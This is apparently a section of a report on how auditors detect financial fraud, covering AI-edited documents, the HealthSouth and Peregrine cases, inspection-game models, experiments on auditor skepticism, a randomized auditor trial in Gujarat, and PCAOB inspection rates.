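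Results for images generated from scratch are less worrying. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available image models and found that they imitated the look of identity documents but did not reproduce the structure and forensic details of real ones. This finding gives auditors limited comfort, because an ordinary invoice has few security features to reproduce, and a forger who edits a genuine PDF keeps most of its structure. Image models have also improved since that test.

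Software may catch some forgeries that people miss. However, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on identity documents, describes a gap between how detectors perform on benchmarks and in use. It attributes part of this gap to test data that represent AI-made forgeries poorly.

As of late 2026, AI tools can edit financial documents well enough to get past experienced reviewers who judge them by appearance. No one knows how often people use such documents to deceive auditors. ACFE's list of concealment methods has no separate entry for AI-edited documents.

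### Entries below the auditor's threshold: HealthSouth

A large fraud can also consist of entries that are each too small to attract attention. HealthSouth, an American healthcare company with more than 1,800 facilities, overstated its profits by at least $1.4 billion between 1999 and mid-2002, according to the SEC's March 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*.

| Period | Actual pre-tax profit | Reported pre-tax profit |
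|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −$191 million | $230 million |
| 2000 | $194 million | $559 million |
| 2001 | $9 million | $434 million |
| First half of 2002 | $157 million | $340 million |

These misstatements were far above any materiality threshold. Five percent of the reported profit for 2001 is about $22 million, and the overstatement that year was $425 million.

According to the complaint, senior accounting staff met each quarter to close the gap between actual profit and what Wall Street analysts expected. They chose entries that the auditors would find hard to check:

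1. To raise profit, they mostly reduced the "contractual adjustment", an estimate of the part of patients' bills that insurers would not pay. Because it was an estimate, it left a thinner paper trail than recorded sales.
2. To keep the books in balance, they added false assets of the same total value to the records of individual facilities, under the label "AP Summary".
3. They used a different amount at each facility, since equal increases everywhere would have looked suspicious.
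4. They knew that the auditors questioned new assets at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, so they stayed below it.
5. They passed each adjustment through several intermediate entries to make it harder to trace.

By the third quarter of 2002, the false assets totaled about $800 million. Spread evenly over 1,800 facilities, that would be about $440,000 per facility, built up over several years.

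Splitting a fraud this way defeats a fixed cutoff but not a random sample of dollars. The false assets made up about 10 percent of HealthSouth's total assets, so they were at least 10 percent of its reported fixed assets (property and equipment). If the auditors had drawn 30 dollars at random from the fixed assets, they would have had about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false dollar.

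Even if the auditors had selected a false asset, they might not have exposed the fraud. During the audit for 2000, the auditors questioned an addition at one facility. The accounting staff took a real invoice for an asset of similar value at another facility, changed it to name the first facility, and gave it to the auditors. When the auditors asked for a facility's list of assets, the staff printed a new version that replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset the facility did not have. An auditor who went to the facility and asked to see the asset could have exposed either trick.

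The complaint's claims are the SEC's allegations, including the claim that the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, ordered the scheme. A jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2005, according to Accounting Today's *SEC poised to file civil charges against Scrushy*. But more than a dozen other former executives had pleaded guilty to charges related to the company's accounting, so the fraud itself is not in serious doubt.

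### A bank confirmation that never reached the bank: Peregrine

Auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances partly because the company's own papers may be false. At Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker, the owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, answered these requests himself. Peregrine had to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. Wasendorf stole from one of them and forged documents to hide the shortfall, which had grown to more than $200 million by 2012.

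Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and passed it off as the address of the local U.S. Bank branch. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), the federal regulator of futures markets, Peregrine's auditor let the company's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and decide where to send it. The staff gave the auditor the form and an envelope, and she mailed it to the post office box. Wasendorf then forged a bank employee's signature on the reply.

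The auditor had sent the request herself, as auditing standards require, but the company had given her the address. The CFTC found many other faults in her work and barred her from practicing before it. She ran a one-person firm and lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker.

Larger organizations also missed the fraud. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, mailed its own confirmation requests to the same post office box in 2010 and 2011. It had taken the address from a letter that appeared to come from the bank. NFA president Daniel Roth told a Senate committee that banks often use post office boxes for such requests (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012). He listed other forgeries, including bank statements, deposit tickets and printouts of online balances. The CFTC examined Peregrine in 2007 and 2008 and didn't find the fraud either (InvestmentNews,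 *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews*, 2012).

The size of the gap appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013):

| Date | Balance in Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $207 million | less than $10 million |
| March 2011 | $218 million | less than $10 million |
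| July 2012 | $225 million | about $5 million |

The NFA did receive one genuine reply, in May 2011, when a bank employee filled in its form with the true balance of $7.1 million and returned it, according to the CFTC's filing against the bank, *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013). The employee also gave a copy to Wasendorf, who changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent his version to the NFA. The fraud lasted another year. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that closely matches this account of the two replies, with the false figure arriving by fax a few days after the true one.

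The bank also had reasons for suspicion. The CFTC alleged that, at Wasendorf's request, the bank's computer system carried a note not to confirm the account's balance. The same bank employee had seen a 2004 Peregrine statement that listed $90 million in the account, although it never held more than $54 million.

The fraud ended in 2012 because the NFA changed how it contacted banks. During an examination that began in June, the NFA told Peregrine it was moving to a web-based confirmation system and needed the company's authorization. Wasendorf gave it on Sunday, July 8. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud. Regulators then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on the phone, and the manager reported a balance of about $5 million. Wasendorf later pleaded guilty and received a 50-year sentence. He admitted he had been forging bank documents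 since the early 1990s.

The web-based system would have kept the request out of the mail, where Wasendorf could intercept it, but would not have protected against a bank employee who was part of the fraud.

### Collusion and management override

Many checks depend on two people not colluding. For example, one employee approves a payment and another sends it, or a customer confirms how much it owes the company. The PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, an older fraud standard, lists collusion and forged documents as reasons good audits can miss fraud.

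In ACFE's 2026 survey, 49 percent of cases involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more. Collusion may make larger thefts possible, or larger schemes may need more people. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, so these figures are not evidence that collusion keeps a fraud hidden longer.

Collusion with outsiders is a particular problem for auditors because they treat outsiders' evidence as more reliable than the company's own. Vendors made up 29 percent of the accomplices in ACFE's cases and customers 11 percent. The distributor with a secret right to return $2 million of pumps can sign an auditor's form confirming that it owes $2 million and leave out the side agreement. The auditor then has a genuine reply from the right address that supports a false sale.

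Managers can often get the same help by giving orders. The staff who altered HealthSouth's invoice worked for the people who wanted the profits inflated. Wasendorf needed less help, because he alone controlled the account and the information about it.

ACFE's examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of cases, second to a lack of controls at 33 percent. Override accounted for about a fifth of the cases at every level, including those committed by ordinary employees, so the category covers anyone who gets around a control, not just managers.

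### How often an auditor must check to deter fraud

The sampling formula assumes that false items stay put while the auditor samples. HealthSouth's accountants moved false entries to where the auditors did not look. As the economist Dassiou points out, an audit changes whether and how a client commits fraud, but not how it makes honest mistakes. The auditor knows this too and adjusts the audit.

Economists study such situations with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may gain by breaking the rules. In a simple version, a manager decides whether to falsify an account. The manager gains g if nobody finds the fraud and loses L if the auditor does. The auditor checks the account thoroughly with frequency q, and each check finds an existing fraud with probability d. The manager's expected gain from fraud is:

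g × (1 − qd) − L × qd

Fraud stops paying when this falls to zero or below, which requires:

q ≥ g ÷ (d × (g + L))

Suppose that the manager gains 1 if the fraud succeeds and loses 4 if it fails.

| Chance that a check finds the fraud (d) | How often the auditor must check (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 10% | No frequency is enough |

At a 10 percent detection rate, fraud pays even if the auditor checks every time, because the manager expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. So if managers know that their forgeries usually pass, the prospect of an audit may no longer deter them at all.

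A larger penalty can make up for weak checks. If there is a check every time, the penalty needed to deter fraud is at least g × (1 − d) ÷ d, where g is the gain from the fraud and d is the chance that it is exposed. By the earlier rough estimate, auditors are first to expose about one fraud in 30 at large listed companies. If nobody else ever exposed fraud, the penalty would have to be 29 times the gain. But if one fraud in three comes to light by any route, a penalty of twice the gain is enough. On these figures, most of the deterrence comes from the other people who might expose the fraud.

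The required frequency deters fraud only if the manager believes the auditor will keep to it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people game scoring systems, distinguishes checks the inspector has publicly committed to from checks that are hidden or optional. People respond to a hidden check according to how likely they think it is.

An auditor who can choose how much to check has a reason to check less. If checking deters all fraud, each check costs money and finds nothing. But if the auditor stops checking, fraud becomes profitable again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models checks that can miss a violation. In the model's only equilibrium, both sides act partly at random, so some fraud always remains.

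The amount of fraud that remains depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), an inspection costs k, a successful one earns r, and the equilibrium rate of violations is k ÷ r. If an inspection detects fraud that is present only with probability d, the rate becomes k ÷ (d × r). For example, if an inspection costs the auditor 1 and finding a fraud earns 10, the fraud rate is 10 percent with perfect inspections and 40 percent when d is 25 percent.

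The penalty L does not appear in that formula. If L rises from 4 to 9 and checks are perfect, the auditor checks 10 percent of the time instead of 20, and the fraud rate stays at 10 percent. Harsher penalties reduce fraud in this game only if something stops the auditor from checking less often, such as a rule that requires certain checks.

### Fuller models and their limits

Fellingham and Newman brought this reasoning to auditing in 1985. *Optimal dynamic auditing based on game theory* (Anastasopoulos and Asteriou, 2019) describes their model, in which the client chooses how hard to work at preventing misstatements and the auditor chooses how hard to look for them. The auditor never chooses to do thorough work every time, because a client who expected that would be careful and the extra work would be wasted. But in a later version of the model, where some clients have riskier records than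 others, the auditor may always do thorough work.

Newman, Patterson and Smith made the game more realistic by letting the auditor read the company's reported profit before planning the audit. The auditor works harder when reported profit is higher, and a dishonest manager allows for this when choosing what profit to report. The manager does better than if the auditor had planned without seeing the figure. An auditor who plans from the client's accounts therefore gives the client some influence over the plan, much as HealthSouth's auditors did by using a threshold that the company knew.

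Such models are better at showing why auditors and managers react to each other than at predicting how much fraud there will be. They assume both sides know the gains, the penalties and the chance of detection, and calculate well. When people played the two roles in laboratory experiments, Fellingham and Newman's model failed to predict much of what they did. It described the auditors best in games where, in theory, they should check at random.

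The simple game also treats fraud as a single choice, but many frauds trap the people who start them. According to the SEC's complaint, HealthSouth's accounting staff wanted to abandon the scheme as early as 1997. But stopping would not have removed the false assets already on the books. Once a fraud is under way, confessing guarantees the penalty, while continuing brings it only if someone finds the fraud. Unless confession earns a much lighter penalty, the threat of an audit deters people mainly before they make the first false entry.

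## How auditors judge warning signs and what they are rewarded for

Suppose the pump company reports that sales grew 9 percent in a year when it lost a fifth of its customers. One auditor never compares the two figures. Another compares them but accepts the sales director's explanation that the remaining customers are ordering more. A third doubts the explanation but runs the same tests as last year. All three may sign a clean opinion, but their failures need different remedies. Training might help an auditor who doesn't notice the sign, but it will do little for one who has learned that following up doubts is bad for a career.

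### Partners who missed real frauds

In *Detecting deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners at international accounting firms to review four cases describing real companies, without telling them that all four had committed financial fraud. Many partners missed the manipulation, while a few detected it consistently. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) report in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* that fewer than half of the partners caught the fraud in this study and in a similar one from 1995.

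A computer model that Johnson and colleagues built detected the frauds from the same cases, so the evidence was there to find. The model analyzes each inconsistency in terms of what managers want and what they could do to get it. Suppose the pump company starts assuming that its machines will last 15 years instead of 10. An auditor who checks whether 15 years is plausible may well find that it is. Asking what managers gain would also show that the change lowers this year's costs, perhaps by just enough to reach a profit target.

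Most auditors encounter fraud too rarely to learn this habit at work. Johnson and colleagues think the successful partners brought it from everyday life, where everyone has some experience of deception. They attribute the failures to gaps in the accounting knowledge needed to apply it. The model reproduced 84 of the 96 results (24 partners times four cases), but the researchers had adjusted it to fit each partner's errors, so the match is weaker support than it seems. Because every case was a fraud, the study can't show whether the successful partners were perceptive or simply suspicious of everyone.

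### A lean toward honest explanations

Hobson and colleagues also included honest companies. They recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners and directors. Each auditor judged four companies using basic financial statements and a few minutes of a chief executive answering analysts' questions. The researchers drew the companies from a pool of ten, five of which had later corrected their accounts in connection with fraud, an investigation or a shareholder lawsuit. They told the auditors that half of the pool was fraudulent.

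Half of the auditors also received a hint that people often feel uneasy when they say something they know is untrue, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception. The hint included no instructions for recognizing the discomfort.

| Share of companies judged correctly | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies | 83% | 72% |

Without the hint, auditors did no better on the fraudulent companies than tossing a coin. They called only 31 percent of the companies fraudulent, although they knew that about half were. With the hint, they caught clearly more frauds. They also seemed to accuse more honest companies, though with only 121 usable judgments that difference could be due to chance.

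The hint would probably help less in practice. For eight of the ten companies, the researchers had picked the recordings in which voice analysis showed the widest differences in discomfort, with the fraudulent companies showing more. The auditors were therefore listening for a cue that the researchers knew was there. The hint did not help accounting students, who scored 47 percent on the fraudulent companies with it and 50 percent without it.

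Hobson and colleagues argue that experienced auditors can perceive signs of fraud but have learned to overlook them or explain them away, because false accusations are damaging. The auditors' notes fit this. At the fraudulent companies, auditors with the hint flagged 32 percent of the sentences related to the fraud, compared with 21 percent for those without it, and both groups flagged about 15 percent of the remaining sentences. But the notes would look the same if auditors without the hint had not been listening for discomfort. An earlier experiment that Hobson and colleagues review is better evidence of explaining away, because auditors who had to assess the quality of a client's accounting objectively still tended to favor the aggressive method the client wanted.

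Standard setters have tried to remove wording that might encourage this. The old international fraud standard told auditors to stay skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of managers' honesty, and let them accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the revised standard drops both passages because they could weaken skepticism. But the general principle about documents remains in another standard, so auditors' practice may not change much.

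### Noticing a sign and leaving the tests alone

In a working-paper version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report an experiment that distinguishes noticing a warning sign from acting on it. 110 audit seniors, with almost three years of auditing experience on average, reviewed the sales of a sporting goods business that reported growth of 9 percent. The other financial figures were consistent with this growth, but the numbers of customers, employees and patents had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 percent, depending on the version of the case. Participants were warned that extra tests would probably exceed the budget and annoy the client.

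Half of the auditors had just received an ordinary evaluation for earlier work. In this group, 35 percent asked for more testing when the other measures had fallen by 1 percent, and 70 percent did so when the drop was 41 percent. The auditors generally recognized that the larger drop was harder to reconcile with rising sales, but 30 percent of those in this group who saw it concluded that the sales figure needed no more work.

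Auditors who respond to a risk may respond ineffectively, for example by enlarging a sample of invoices when the invoices are forged. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, gave audit managers a case with a high risk of fraud and asked them to plan their tests. A panel of fraud experts had identified which changes to the standard plan would be effective. Some managers first considered how the client might be hiding a fraud, and some discussed the case in a group. Either step led to more effective changes than doing neither, but combining the two brought no clear further gain. The study measured the quality of the plans, so it doesn't show how many more frauds the tests would have caught.

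Auditing standards require the team to discuss fraud on every audit. *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* reports an experiment in which such discussions produced fewer ideas overall but more good ones. The teams then rated the risk of fraud higher, especially when there was a fraud. But when Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins (2010) collected reports from 179 real audits for *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, they found that the quality of the discussions varied considerably.

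### Why most suspicion finds nothing

Auditors have some reason to lean toward honest explanations, because most warning signs have one. Suppose that 2 percent of an accounting firm's clients have a material fraud. A certain warning sign appears at 70 percent of those clients and at 10 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 clients:

- frauds with the sign: 20 × 70% = 14
- honest clients with the sign: 980 × 10% = 98
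- chance that a client with the sign has a fraud: 14 ÷ (14 + 98) = 1 in 8

This warning sign is a good one because it is seven times as common at fraudulent clients as at honest ones. But an auditor who investigates it every time will find no fraud in seven of eight cases, and will miss the 6 frauds that don't show it.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is.

| Clients with a material fraud | Investigations that find nothing |
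|---|---|
| 2% | 88% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 10% | 56% |

The last row matches the Andersen experiment's estimated rate of fraud at large listed companies, although not all of those frauds made the accounts materially wrong. Few auditors see fraud nearly that often in their own work. In the experiment with audit seniors, 26 percent said they had never detected a material misstatement, whether from error or fraud.

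A more selective sign would waste less effort, but it would have to be extremely selective. If fraud is present at 2 percent of clients, half of the investigations will find it only if the sign appears at no more than 1.4 percent of honest clients. *Detecting Infrequent Deception* similarly concluded that finding rare deception through routine lie detector screening would take far more accuracy than even the tests' most enthusiastic supporters claimed.

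The auditor could instead wait for a second, independent sign that is equally good. Both signs would appear together at about 10 fraudulent clients and 10 honest ones, so half of the investigations would find fraud. But the auditor would ignore half of the frauds.

The same arithmetic applies to the hint about executives' discomfort. Auditors without the hint accused 43 percent of the fraudulent companies and 17 percent of the honest ones. Auditors with it accused 70 percent of the fraudulent companies and 28 percent of the honest ones. If only 2 percent of companies were fraudulent, the hint would help auditors find more frauds, but only about one accusation in 20 would be correct with or without it.

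An investigation that finds nothing may still be worth making. If each one takes 100 hours at $200 an hour, eight cost $160,000. That is a small price for exposing one fraud at a company like the pump maker, where a misstatement becomes material at about $4 million. Investors are therefore better off paying for all eight even if seven find nothing, but the auditor who carries them out may see it differently.

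### Lower marks for a justified search

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had audit supervisors evaluate a staff member who had investigated an inconsistency. Only the result of the investigation differed between versions, not the staff member's reasoning or actions. Supervisors gave lower marks when the investigation found no misstatement, even though the skepticism had been appropriate.

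The supervisors had the same description of the work in both versions, so the result gave them no further evidence of its quality, as it could have if they had not known what work was done. They learned only that the extra hours had produced no correction to the accounts. Hours matter because audit firms often absorb the cost when a job exceeds its budget, and keeping to the budget is one of the main objective measures in an auditor's evaluation. Firms then rank auditors against colleagues at the same level, so a slightly lower mark can affect pay and promotion.

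Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study and found the same penalty. Across the two studies, supervisors did not reward fruitless skepticism even when the staff member had asked for approval beforehand or had explained the extra hours in the budget file, or when the client's audit committee was likely to protect the team from the costs.

The experiment with audit seniors was designed mainly to test another possible correction, rewarding the behavior directly. In the case, each auditor had earlier investigated a change in the client's depreciation, found nothing and gone over budget. Half learned that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations", and the other half "met expectations". All of them then reviewed the sporting goods sales.

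The reward did not make auditors more skeptical overall, since the two groups asked for more testing about equally often across all versions of the case. But the rewarded auditors did not respond to how serious the warning sign was. When the other measures had fallen by 41 percent, only 44 percent of them asked for more testing, compared with 70 percent of the unrewarded group. Fewer also planned to mention the problem to their manager (53 percent compared with 79 percent).

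Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's explanation is that rewarded auditors want to quit while ahead. Auditors know rewards for fruitless work are rare, so one who gets a reward does not expect another and tries to protect the good rating. With about 18 auditors in each version, the gap between 70 and 44 percent could be due to chance. But the published study's abstract, included in North Carolina State University's *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021), reports that rewards could backfire this way across three experiments.

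Consistent rewards may work better than a single unexpected one. Auditors who said their own managers would reward a justified search that found nothing reported more motivation to be skeptical. In a survey of 127 auditors, most of whom had evaluated subordinates, those who expected their own superiors to approve of such work gave it higher marks. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a firm can't change how junior staff behave without also changing how partners judge managers.

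### Changing who pays the auditor: a trial in India

Budgets are tight partly because accounting firms compete for clients on price. Being paid by the client may also give auditors a reason to avoid bad news, even if nobody intends to mislead. The clearest test of this comes from environmental audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

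Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported the readings to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

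The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning the plant |
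| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the repeat checks |

To check the auditors' reports, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, near the end of the second year. Auditors reported that dust and other particles from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93 percent of plants, but the colleges found that 59 percent of the plants exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. A report that narrowly passes satisfies the plant and attracts less attention than one that passes easily.

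The results for all pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates, are:

| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors | Colleges | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5% |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

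About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Limiting the influence of a few extreme readings under the old system reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks. If a central fund pays auditors more but nobody checks their readings, they can take the money and invent the readings. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus for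 accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped by itself, but this comparison was over time and not randomized.

### How far the result applies to financial audits

Accounting firms face the same basic conflict of interest. The trial shows that auditors who report falsely under one set of incentives can report far more truthfully under another, with no new training. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and financial audits differ in several ways from the audits they studied.

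The most important difference is whether the auditor knows the truth. In Gujarat, auditors could measure the pollution but often chose not to, or ignored the result. Better incentives can correct that. They help less when an auditor tests the right invoice but mistakes a skilled forgery for a genuine one, although a motivated auditor may also call the customer.

Financial audits are also harder to check than pollution readings, which a second team can repeat within two weeks using the same method. Another accounting firm could recount the pump company's inventory or write to its bank. But no instrument can measure whether the company's estimate of future warranty claims is honest, and two careful auditors may disagree about it. If auditors were paid for agreeing with a second firm, they might try to guess what that firm would accept.

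The audit system for listed American companies is also already less corrupt than Gujarat's was, because independent directors choose the auditor and the PCAOB inspects a sample of audits. Gujarat's 80 percent fall in false reports is therefore a poor forecast for American companies, since much of it came from auditors who had barely been doing the job.

Research on credit ratings suggests that being paid by the client matters in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't randomized, and rating agencies don't audit accounts, but company-paid agencies do depend on the companies they judge.

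### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the present system reply that an accounting firm has more to lose than one client's fee, because a scandal can drive away other clients and bring lawsuits. Two of Dyck and colleagues' results fit this argument. Accounting firms with more fraud among their clients won less new business, and auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after Arthur Andersen's collapse. Beaulieu (2001) also found, in an experiment with 63 Canadian audit partners, that those who doubted a finance chief's integrity judged the risk to be higher and so recommended gathering more evidence and charging higher fees.

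But the threat of punishment works only if someone is likely to discover the failure. Gujarat's auditors routinely filed false reports until the repeat checks began, even though they could lose their certificates for it.

Liability can even discourage auditors from recording their doubts. Eutsler, Nickell and Robb (2016) reviewed SEC enforcement over alleged accounting frauds from 1995 to 2012 and found that the SEC was more likely to act against the auditor if the last audit report before the fraud came out had warned that the company might not survive. The researchers suggest that such a warning shows the auditor knew of a condition that often leads to fraud. The warning itself may not be the cause, since companies close to failure may cause larger losses and attract closer scrutiny of everyone involved. In ordinary bankruptcies, however, other research they cite finds that a warning generally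 lowers the auditor's risk of a lawsuit.

Exposing fraud brings auditors few benefits to offset these risks. They may lose the client, and Hobson and colleagues note that the 2010 law offering rewards for reporting securities violations excludes auditors.

The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of how severe the punishment for missing a fraud would have to be to motivate an individual auditor. One in eight clients with the warning sign has a fraud. If one in three frauds is exposed, an auditor who ignores the sign will be punished in about 4 percent of cases (12.5% × 0.33). An auditor who investigates will find nothing, and risk a lower mark, in 87.5 percent. If finding a fraud brings no reward, the punishment for missing one has to be about 21 times as bad as the lower mark before investigating is in the auditor's interest.

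A lawsuit could easily cost the firm that much. But a junior auditor gets the lower mark this year, and the fraud may not be discovered until years later, when someone else is on the audit. Turnover is high enough for this to matter. In research that Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite, people who had not worked on an audit the year before put in about half of its hours.

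## What regulators find when they inspect audits

Regulators can find auditors' mistakes by inspecting audits, even when the fraud those auditors missed stays hidden. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 20 percent that year to 8 percent in 2025. People disagree about whether the audits or the inspections changed.

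### From the audit file to a published report

The PCAOB inspects an accounting firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the main steps:

1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's recently completed audits and the parts of each one to examine, such as revenue. The firm has no say in the choice.
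2. They read the auditors' files on those parts and interview the audit team.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If that doesn't resolve it, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply.
4. The PCAOB decides which deficiencies to include in its report.
5. It publishes the report, which names the accounting firm but not the companies it audited.

An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report before the PCAOB's board and can then take its case to the SEC, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

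The PCAOB picks some audits at random, but it chooses most because it sees a heightened risk of material misstatement, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. The inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week at the auditor's office, according to Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*. Aobdia also cites a survey in which partners at large firms said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would inspect.

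Inspection results would be less informative if auditors could predict which audits would be inspected. Accounting firms also inspect their own audits, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that these inspections are often predictable. Audit teams put extra effort into the audits that inspectors later choose, which makes a good rating more likely.

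### What a Part I.A deficiency means

The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the inspection report. A Part I.A deficiency means that the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion on the company's accounts, or its separate opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting, without enough suitable evidence.

Suppose the pump company's auditor tests sales using a list from the company's system but never checks that the list is complete and accurate. Inspectors could record a deficiency even if every sale was genuine. The auditor may then do the missing work and confirm that the accounts were right.

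An audit deficiency doesn't prove that the company's accounts were wrong, let alone that the auditor missed a fraud. The PCAOB often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because its inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books. A report without deficiencies doesn't guarantee that a firm's audits were sound either, since inspectors examine only parts of some audits.

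### Deficiency rates since 2020

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market's value. The table combines figures from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

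| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| All inspected firms | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% | – |

The years are those of the inspections, which mostly cover accounts for the year before.

Two other large firms also improved but still had far higher rates than the Big Four. BDO's rate fell from 86 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025, and Grant Thornton's fell from 54 to 48 to 33 percent. Each firm's yearly rate is based on about 30 audits.

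Results were worse for audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects under a separate program. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75 percent in 2024. This count may be broader than the Part I.A count. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports that the sample was 103 audits by 61 audit firms, and that some of those firms had not considered the risk of fraud when they chose which journal entries to test.

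### Better audits or weaker inspections?

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he describes the political pressure on the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

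Kramer's first argument is statistical. The Big Four went from 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 to 20 out of 256 in 2025. He puts the odds of so large a change happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for Ernst & Young alone, which went from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64.

These odds make it unlikely that luck explains the whole fall. But they compare 2025 with a year when the rate was already falling, so they don't show that anything new happened. Kramer therefore also forecasts the 2025 rate from the earlier trend. He gets 14 percent using the results for 2023 and 2024, and 17 percent when he includes 2022. He considers 8 percent improbably low by comparison.

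The forecasts are too imprecise to support that conclusion firmly. Each year's rate comes from roughly 250 audits, and extending a line through those rates magnifies their errors. The margin of error is about ±12 percentage points for the first forecast and about ±8 for the second. A rate of 8 percent is well within the first range and just outside the second. The rate has also moved almost as fast before, rising from 16 to 26 percent in one year.

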